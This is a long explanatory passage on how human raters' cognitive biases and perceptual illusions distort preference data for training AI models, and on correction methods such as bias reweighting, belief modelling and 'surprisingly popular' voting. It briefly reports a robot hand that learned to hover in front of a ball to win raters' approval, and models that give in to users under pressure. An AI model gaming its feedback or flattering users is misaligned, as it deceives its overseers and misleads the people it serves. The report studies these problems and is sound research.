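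Newer systems can do much better. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker whose verdicts sometimes contradicted the labels in existing datasets. Experts re-examined 30 of these disagreements blind and sided with the fact-checker on 28. The experts could use language models, which may have shared some of the fact-checker's errors.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which automatic grading had rejected a model's answer. They decided whether each rejection was the fault of the question or its official solution, the grader, or the model. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. On 34 of those, they agreed that the model wasn't at fault but disagreed about what was. On the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. The students also saw an AI-written preliminary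 review, which may have increased their agreement.

### The case for human-like answers

Checks like these assume that an answer closer to logic or the facts is better. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question this assumption for cognitive biases. They argue that many biases are useful adaptations to particular situations, and that removing one is never neutral because somebody has to choose what replaces it. They suggest developers could keep a bias that performs well in the real world.

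There is good evidence that simple shortcuts can work well. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks the available clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that separates the cities, such as having a major-league soccer team. Averaged over 20 studies, this rule predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. It used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the original data better, but partly by fitting chance variation that didn't recur in new cases.

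The researchers judged take-the-best by whether it picked the city that really was larger. By that standard, a model should give the human answer when the human answer is correct, and the argument offers no support for a shortcut on problems where it leads to a wrong answer. The disease-test problem shows how much this depends on the situation. If half the people taking the test were ill, the chance that a positive result is right would be

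0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The common answer of 95% would be correct in a clinic where half the patients have the disease, but it is nearly 50 times too high when 1 person in 1,000 is ill.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also argues that some biases help models decide, but its own results suggest that checking for bias helps a lot, at least on questions with known answers. The paper tested three older models on 205 multiple-choice questions about the base-rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy and six other errors. Without prompts about bias, GPT-4 answered 33% correctly. It scored 68% when asked to define cognitive bias and look for examples in its decision, and 79% when the prompt named the bias being tested, which is a large hint.

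Dentella and colleagues are more persuasive about decisions that depend on values. In one example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. Logic alone can't determine whether it should turn, so a model without a bias towards inaction isn't necessarily a better adviser. Their medical example is weaker. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. Dentella and colleagues reply that physicians may choose a hopeful wording for good reasons, such as how the treatment compares with the alternatives. That may be a reason to use the hopeful wording, but a patient who thinks the first treatment is safer is still mistaken.

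People may also be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. He also imagines someone asking whether a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week or within a year. A sensible person might say "within a week", taking "within a year" to mean after the first week. Gigerenzer also doubts that the laws of probability apply to a single event, such as whether Linda is a bank teller.

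Asking instead how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, avoids both objections. Gigerenzer reports that wording of this kind cuts the error rate from about 85% to 20% or less. Kahneman and Tversky reply in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that judgements of frequency can also be badly biased, which Gigerenzer accepts. For training, this means rewording the question before calling the raters wrong. Raters who still give the larger number for feminist bank tellers have made a mistake that can't be explained by how they read "probable".

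Researchers can also be wrong about what counts as a bias. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky studied the "hot hand", the belief that basketball players are more likely to score after a run of successful shots. They found no such effect and called the belief a cognitive illusion. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the 1985 study's method was biased.

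Their simplest example uses three flips of a fair coin. Someone writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, then works out what proportion of those flips are heads. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, have no such flip. The others are equally likely:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
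| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average proportion is 2.5/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, even though every flip has a 50% chance of being a head. HHH has two heads that follow another head, but it counts only once in the average. By the same reasoning, a player without a hot hand should appear to do slightly worse after a run of hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the 1985 data showed clear evidence of hot hands.

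Players and fans were therefore right about basketball, and a developer who trained a model to reject the hot hand would have taught it an error. But nearly all the researchers and students with whom Miller and Sanjurjo discussed the coin example wrongly expected the proportion to be one half. A model should keep the answer that the proof supports, even when most people expect a different one.

### What people mean by "the larger circle"

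Sometimes people want an answer that describes what they see. Type designers draw a round letter such as O slightly taller than X, because otherwise it would look too short. A model that helps design a typeface has to account for how tall the letters will look as well as how tall they are.

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. If someone looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion refers to "the larger red circle", a model has to work out that they mean the one surrounded by small circles, though both are the same size. It could do this by being susceptible to the illusion itself or by knowing how the picture looks to people. If someone asks it to colour the larger circle blue, replying only that neither is larger would be accurate but unhelpful.

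The researchers tested whether models could distinguish how things are in a picture from how they appear. They drew 28 genuine illusions and 28 fake ones, which looked similar but in which the difference suggested by the illusion was real. For each picture, they asked about both the actual feature ("Which red circle is bigger?") and the apparent one ("Which red circle appears bigger?"). In the genuine version of this example, the correct answers are "the same size" and "the left one", while in the fake version both are "the left one".

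| Both questions answered correctly | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61% | 0% |
| People (most common answers) | 62.5% | 100% |

For the models, the second column covers only fakes whose genuine counterpart they had got right. On most of these fakes, they correctly answered that the left circle appeared bigger but wrongly answered that the two circles were actually the same size. The two LLaVA-NeXT models, which scored between 0% and 7% on the genuine illusions, didn't take the second test.

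GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 therefore seemed to distinguish fact from appearance, but they had probably recalled what people usually write about these figures. Familiarity may not fully explain Claude 3.5's errors, since it did nearly as badly when the researchers removed the surrounding elements from the fakes. Both models are now old, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better when Watanabe asked explicitly for the physical fact. The study still shows why a test should ask both how a picture looks and what it contains, since a model can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

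The whole purpose of some models is to match people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose data it hadn't seen, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice each person made, compared with 56% for Llama before this training. It also predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. A researcher who wants to know how students will respond to the Linda problem needs a model that predicts most will choose the feminist bank teller, even though that choice is logically incorrect.

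Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that predicting people's choices doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. They report that other language models, given only information about how a standard decision task works, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This is a reason for caution about treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less to someone who only needs to predict people's choices.

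### Sorting the question first

Before calling an answer biased, a developer should determine whether the question is about the world, how the world appears to people, or one person's taste. Predictions of what people will do belong in the second group, because facts about people also determine whether those predictions are correct.

| The question concerns | Example | What makes an answer right | What a majority of raters can tell a developer |
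|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Are A and B the same grey on the screen? | Measurement or proof | What people believe, which may be false |
| Appearance | Which square looks darker? | What people see | What most people see |
| Taste | Which grey would suit my kitchen? | What the person asking likes | What is popular |

A developer has good reason to protect a model's unpopular answer about the world if a measurement or proof supports it. A model that contradicts most people about how something looks is usually wrong. A developer has no grounds for overriding a rater's stated choice on a matter of taste, though another person may want something else.

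*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI-written medical notes. A note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or leaves it out, so if clinicians disagree about that, one of them has made an error. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of judgement, so disagreement about that is worth recording. The paper also cites an audit of 124 urology consultations, in which three specialists using the same guidelines had only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. An answer key from any one of them would have contained a good deal of personal judgement. However, experts also disagree about difficult facts, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether a question is one of fact or judgement.

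Many practical questions depend on both facts and personal priorities. For example, which treatment a patient should have depends on survival rates and on how the patient weighs a longer life against side effects. A model should give the correct survival rates even if most people believe otherwise, and take the patient's priorities as given.

### Stating the fact and explaining the appearance

A correct answer that looks wrong is easier to accept if it also explains why it looks wrong. For the checker shadow illusion, a model could answer, "A and B are the same grey on the screen. B looks lighter because it seems to lie in shadow, and your eyes correct for the shadow. The two squares will match if you cover everything around them." It could add that B is a light square on the board itself and A is a dark one. Bach notes that people who are asked which square is brighter sensibly judge the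 material, so this addition addresses what many of them meant.

A model can explain the illusion without implying that the reader is foolish. The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT regards the illusion as a success of human vision.

The same approach works for the disease test. After answering 2%, a model could explain that 95% seems right because the test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people. It could then count the false alarms to show a rater who expected 95% why that answer is wrong.

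Wen and colleagues showed that a model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Raters should therefore give more weight to a check they can do themselves, such as covering the board or counting the false alarms, than to a convincing explanation of why people are mistaken.

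## Correcting the data for raters' biases

Developers who know that raters misjudge certain questions can still use the raters' choices. They can model how people err and use that model to estimate what the raters would have chosen without the error. However, they can't build the model from the choices alone.

### Why choices alone don't reveal a bias

Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee every morning. Two explanations fit equally well:

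- Ann prefers tea and picks what she prefers.
- Ann prefers coffee and picks what she doesn't prefer.

Raters' choices alone can't show whether raters prefer the answers they choose or prefer the other answers and choose badly. We dismiss the second explanation only because of what we already assume about people, and observing more choices won't rule it out. The standard formula for raters' choices can't separate the two explanations either, because it depends only on the difference in reward multiplied by β, which is positive if the rater tends to choose the answer they value more and negative if they tend to choose the one they value less. A rater with β = 1 who values the wrong answer 1.1 points above the correct one will choose the wrong answer 75% of the time. A rater with β = −1 who values the correct answer 1.1 points above the wrong one will also choose the wrong answer 75% of the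 time.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Observing the person for longer wouldn't identify their reward function, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of what they do in every situation.

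When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from how they act. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner (how the person chooses actions) and the reward (what the person wants). Two of the shortest explanations are that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, and that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

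Favoring simpler explanations can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program. These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational. For factual questions, the modest assumption that raters want correct answers may be enough. Bayes' theorem shows that 2% is the right answer to the disease-test problem, so a developer who makes that assumption can attribute raters' preference for 95% to error. Developers have no such outside check on matters of taste.

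### Learning how people err

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn a person's bias from data. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People would recognise that the student underestimated the work. A program that attributed the behaviour to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft to let the student write it again.

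The experiment used simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned rationally. Others were short-sighted, misjudged how reliably their moves would work, or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Half of the simulated people also chose their moves with some randomness. A program inferred the rewards from their behaviour and planned its own route. Its score was the reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum possible.

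| How the program interpreted the behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed rationality with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, with the true rewards given for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This version predicted people's moves on new grids better than any other version, but it learned almost nothing about what people wanted. For fully rational people, its predictions were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. Accurate predictions of raters' choices are therefore poor evidence that a developer has separated the raters' preferences from their biases.

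All five versions used a neural network that only approximated planning. Replacing it with an exact planning program raised the score for fully rational people from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that using the network reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. But the exact program relied on people being fully rational, and it scored only 8.7% on otherwise rational people whose moves included some randomness.

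The 89.5% result suggests that developers collecting preference data could include questions with known answers in the raters' work, learn from them how the raters err, and use that to correct the ratings on other questions. This works only if raters make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of questions. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption in their own experiment and called it strong, because people may have different biases on different tasks.

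### The cost of a wrong model

Standard reward models treat raters' mistakes as random noise. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this assumption on simulated people with several systematic biases. In some cases, inferring rewards this way was worse than ignoring the people's behaviour and keeping the original guess. Assuming the right type of bias often worked better than assuming random noise, even when the program misjudged how strong the bias was.

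Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour does, if the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, the program had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. They measured its uncertainty by log loss, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 when the program considers all four equally likely. The loss was still 1.383 after the program watched a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but only 0.690 after it watched one who planned three steps ahead. The far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, while the short-sighted one drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

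Raters' random errors can help show how much better one answer is than another. A rater who makes no errors will always pick the better answer, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. Raters who sometimes make errors will pick the better answer more often when the gap is larger.

How accurate does a model of human error have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their worst case changes people's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an extra condition, they prove that

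average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of people

The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real choices and those it predicts. The constant c is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. Roughly, the condition requires that people who prefer an option still prefer it when it becomes more rewarding. For example, someone who likes chocolate better than vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues show that some simple navigation tasks break this condition.

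They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate the effect of gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

This is good news for developers whose model of raters is slightly wrong. But the standard model can be very wrong when raters share an error. If the correct answer is 1 point better, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose it, when perhaps only 25% do. The experiments by Shah, Chan and Hong also inferred rewards from people's actions, and mostly from simulated people, so they provide little evidence of how well such corrections would work on comparisons between written answers.

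### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues apply this approach to RLHF without modelling each bias in detail. For each comparison, an LLM judge estimates the probability, D, that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then gives that comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The researchers chose both using separate validation data. On the larger of their two datasets, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of logistic(3) ≈ 0.953, and one with D = 0.5 gets logistic(−3) ≈ 0.047.

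To see the effect, take a question on which 75% of raters choose the wrong answer. Suppose the judge gives the wrong choices D = 0.5 and the correct choices D = 0.3. When training begins with equal scores, each group of choices pulls the reward model towards its own answer with a strength proportional to its size times its β:

- towards the wrong answer: 0.75 × 0.047 ≈ 0.035
- towards the correct answer: 0.25 × 0.953 ≈ 0.238

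Training pulls nearly seven times as strongly toward the correct answer and settles with it about 2.6 points ahead. If β were the same for every comparison, the wrong answer would instead lead by ln 3 / β. Changing that fixed β would alter the size of the lead but couldn't reverse it.

For the same reason, the judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. If every choice on a tricky question got a low β, the wrong choices would still outnumber the correct ones by three to one. In Horter and colleagues' test on their smaller dataset, the tuned model answered 54.6% of questions correctly when β depended on the chosen answer, but only 9.4% when it depended on the question alone.

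The smaller dataset was Zhong and colleagues' set of 205 questions about cognitive biases. The larger was Malberg and colleagues' benchmark without its items on stereotyping. The researchers reduced each question to a biased answer and an unbiased one, then generated preference labels themselves, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the unbiased answer. They trained reward models on these labels and used them to tune Mistral 7B, a small open model. On 2,900 test questions from the larger dataset, the tuned models gave the correct answer this often:

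| Correct to biased labels in training | Fixed β = 1 | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before tuning, the model scored 42.4%, a little below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The fixed-β result is useful evidence by itself because it compares the same model before and after training on preferences with a consistent error. Correct answers fell from 42.4% to 1.8%, which is the pattern the earlier derivation predicts for a penalty this weak (λ was 0.04). Other fixed values of β, and values assigned at random, did about as badly.

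Varying β also helped a second model, Qwen3 8B, which rose from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0% after. On the smaller dataset, Mistral scored 49.2% with varying β and about 9–10% with a fixed β. That test had only 21 questions, so Mistral's 8.3-point gain with varying β over the untuned model could be due to chance. Tuning on the larger dataset barely changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

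No human raters took part in these experiments. In ordinary preference data, most comparisons probably involve no known bias, which makes biased choices harder to detect. Suppose 75 of 10,000 choices are biased, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the unbiased ones. It will flag about 68 biased choices and 496 unbiased ones, so only 12% of its flags will be right. Giving less weight to 5% of the unbiased choices may do little harm if they are spread evenly. It could do more harm if they are mostly cases where the rater chose a correct answer that sounds wrong.

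On the larger dataset, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the least biased option by the benchmark's own measure, because questions such as how much to spend on advertising have no right answer. A score of 67.6% therefore means the model usually avoided the option that counts as biased on that measure.

### When the judge shares the error

The method worked best for biases the judge could recognise. Across the types of bias in the larger dataset, the correlation between the judge's accuracy and the gain over fixed β was 0.84. For each of the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share rose by one point at most.

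This makes the method circular for errors that the judge shares with raters. If the judge marks 95% as the right answer to the disease-test problem, it will mark a choice of 2% as biased. In the worked example, this would swap the two values of D, and the correction would make the bias much worse. The wrong answer would lead by about 4.9 points, compared with 1.1 if the developer had left β at 1.

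Horter and colleagues tested how well the method works with an unreliable judge by adding random noise to the judge's scores. Even when this lowered the judge's accuracy from 83% to 57%, by the researchers' measure the β values still helped more than they harmed. But a judge that shares a human misconception doesn't make random errors, so this test has the same limitation as the label-noise experiments.

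They also suggest that a model may find it easier to recognise a bias than to avoid it, because pretraining text contains many descriptions of biases. Zhong and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-4 did far better on their questions when the prompt named the bias. The argument is less convincing for errors that nobody has described yet.

A few known answers can help correct a judge's errors. On the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. They then reversed its scores for those types. A developer can only do this if they know which bias each comparison involves, which the benchmark labels but ordinary preference data doesn't.

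### The charge of paternalism

A developer who uses this method lets a language model decide that some people didn't really mean what they chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model shouldn't pass on human shortcuts to users who may accept its advice with little questioning.

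The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer can't be right, but weaker for items that depend partly on taste, such as those on loss aversion. If the judge calls a cautious choice biased, the formula will give that choice less weight, just as it would an arithmetic error. Developers could avoid much of this problem by adjusting β only on questions that a proof or measurement can settle.

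### Modelling what raters believe

Sometimes raters want the right thing but are mistaken about what they saw. In a 2017 simulation by Amodei and others, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover in front of the ball instead because people watching on video sometimes gave that good ratings. From the camera's angle, the hand seemed to have grasped the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The true value of the behaviour and the rating it receives are then

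true value = sum of (how far each feature was present × how much the rater cares about it)

rating = sum of (how far the rater believed it was present × how much the rater cares about it)

Suppose the rater is 90% sure that the hand grasped the ball and gives a rating of 0.9. If grasping is the only feature that matters, a grasp must be worth 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The hand didn't grasp the ball, so hovering is worth 0 × 1 = 0. Standard RLHF would have rewarded hovering with 0.9.

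With more features, the ratings may not be enough to determine what the rater cares about. If the rater believes that the robot both grasped and lifted the ball, a rating of 5 gives only the total value of the two. If the rater then gives a 2 to a second clip that seems to show grasping without lifting, grasping is worth 2 and lifting is worth 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features that the rater believes occurred, taken across all the observations, can be added and scaled to produce every combination that can occur.

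This approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the rater's errors are in their beliefs and that the developer knows those beliefs. In the checker-shadow example, the developer would assume that the rater wanted an accurate description and believed that A was darker. The rater's approval would then count in favour of accuracy, and so of the answer "the same shade". But a developer who knows the true shades could simply correct that label. Modelling beliefs is more useful for learning from ratings that include such mistakes how raters weigh accuracy against other qualities, such as brevity.

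Developers will rarely know exactly what a rater believes. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of the rater's beliefs can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, whose internal features might correspond to the features people think in. They present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiment.

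### Surprisingly popular answers

Another approach is to ask raters to predict how other raters will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. They call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose people know that 90% of respondents would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Suppose also that, before considering their own answer, they think the two cases are equally likely.

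By Bayes' theorem, someone who leans towards yes gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 to Philadelphia being the capital. That person predicts that the share of yes answers will be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Someone who leans towards no gives it a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% of people say "yes" and 40% say "no". Their average prediction for the share of "yes" votes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% ≈ 73%. The actual share, 60%, is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence would have given the wrong answer, because "yes" would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "no" would get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

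Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted fairly even splits, and the rule had less opportunity to overturn the majority.

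The rule can recover a correct minority answer only if enough people have evidence for it and predictions overstate the support for the wrong answer. People who know the right answer often raise these predictions, because they expect others to get it wrong. In the Linda problem, for example, 85% of students chose the wrong option. Suppose those students expect 95% of people to agree with them, and the other 15% expect 80% to choose wrongly. The average prediction is then about 93%, which is above the actual 85%, so the rule picks the correct answer. If the majority instead expected only 75% agreement, the average would be about 76%, and the rule would pick the wrong answer. These predictions are invented, so the example doesn't show whether the rule would work on real raters.

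If nearly everyone falls for an illusion, there may be too few informed raters to make a difference. The rule also suits only questions with a right answer, because on a matter of taste, a choice's unexpected popularity is no reason to think it correct.

Collecting the predictions adds work. Developers also often have only a few ratings for each comparison, while the rule's guarantee holds only for a large crowd. Ranking several answers is harder still. Five answers can be ranked in 120 ways, and *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that the original method would require each person to predict how votes will be distributed over every possible ranking.

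Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also applied the idea to groups of answers from a language model. The model answered the same true-or-false question several times and predicted how the answers would split. The training reward favoured accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted, and didn't depend on knowing the correct answer. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. In their theory, the reward encourages the model to report its own belief. It could therefore make a model less likely to give in to a mistaken user, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model itself had learned from people.

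Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, used the "surprisingly popular" rule to combine 125 answers per question from five open models and found no consistent improvement. On a set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets of questions, choosing the opposite did no better than chance. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and the group rarely included a minority that gave the right answer and predicted that the others would get it wrong.

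## Helping raters or replacing their judgement

Reweighting and voting rules work on choices that raters have already made. Developers can also try to prevent mistakes by changing how raters work, or stop relying on raters where a measurement, an outcome or a proof can settle the question.

### Better rating conditions

The simplest change is to let raters say they are unsure. A standard comparison makes them pick an answer even when they have no idea which is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these choices don't express a real preference. They cite decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, and in which an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically. They propose an "unsure" option, a separate score for accuracy and less time pressure, all apparently untested. They did test leaving out raters who judged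 inconsistently, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

An "unsure" button removes guesses, but guesses also dilute an error that many raters share. Suppose 40 of 100 raters believe the wrong answer, 20 know the correct one and 40 would guess. If everyone has to choose, the guesses split evenly and the wrong answer wins 60 to 40, for a learned gap of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4. If the guessers press "unsure", the wrong answer wins 40 to 20 and the learned gap grows to ln 2 ≈ 0.7. The button helps the correct answer only where informed raters outnumber misled ones.

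*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a test of a similar idea, in which raters recorded how much they hesitated. Reward models trained on these labels were 78.9% accurate on held-out test sets, compared with 74.2% for models trained on plain choices and 75.8% for those trained on rating-scale labels. If the test labels came from similar raters, however, reproducing any error the raters shared would also raise a reward model's measured accuracy.

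A separate accuracy score helps when raters notice an error but choose the answer anyway because it is friendlier or better organised. The developer can then see the error, which a single choice would hide, and give accuracy more weight. But a rater who believes that 95% is the right answer to the disease-test problem will also give that answer the higher accuracy score. For fluent wrong answers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

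*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, describes an experiment on giving raters more information. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had guidelines and AI-written notes on matters such as which qualities were important for the request improved it by 1.1 points. However, the same people labelled a different set of comparisons under each condition, and an earlier check had found that the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, only slightly less than the 0.7-point gap between the conditions.

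Time and money seem to help raters less than one might hope. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but took specialist knowledge to recognise as such. Only 21% of participants accepted it, so a majority vote would have rejected a correct answer.

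Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had to type in the right number after each rejection rejected fewer suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

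Extra care can therefore help raters catch slips, but it can't give them a concept they lack. Expertise sometimes provides that concept, though developers still need to test experts on the particular error, since practising internists also made the Linda mistake.

Expertise is little help with perceptual biases, because vision scientists also see square A as darker than square B. Measuring tools, such as a ruler and a colour picker on the rating page, should work better, though no published study appears to have tested this with raters. Raters may not suspect that they need the tools, so the page could display the measured values next to any question about size or colour.

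Raters can also be wrong about the model they are training. Suppose a rater compares two videos of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff edge and the other on a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car never drifts but much worse if it does, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about a car's ability affect people's choices. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. The analysis included 46 people from each group. People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. The group that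 watched neither video didn't differ significantly from the others.

The researchers also trained simulated agents that sometimes moved at random. When an agent did so 50% of the time, its average score was −7.4 with feedback based on that rate and −8.5 with feedback based on a perfect agent. Using the true rate didn't always lead to a higher score. When an agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 1.5 with feedback based on the true rate and 3.1 with feedback based on a perfect agent.

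Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations, or periodically showing them how the latest version behaves. No one has tested whether either approach produces a better model. Both are relevant to choices between risky and safe behaviour, but not to factual questions such as whether A and B match, because the answer doesn't depend on the model's ability.

Working conditions may also affect raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the same people may label disturbing content and rank chatbot answers for the same contractor, so strain from one job could affect the other. This effect is still only a hypothesis. Records of breaks, workload and what raters saw earlier would let developers check whether choices change over a shift, but preference datasets rarely include them.

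### Critiques and debate

Another model can help a rater notice something they have overlooked. It can write a critique listing possible faults in an answer, or two copies of a model can debate, arguing for different answers while a person judges between them. Either method might direct the rater to a clause missing from a contract summary or a line of code that fails. Debate works only if true claims are generally easier to defend than false ones.

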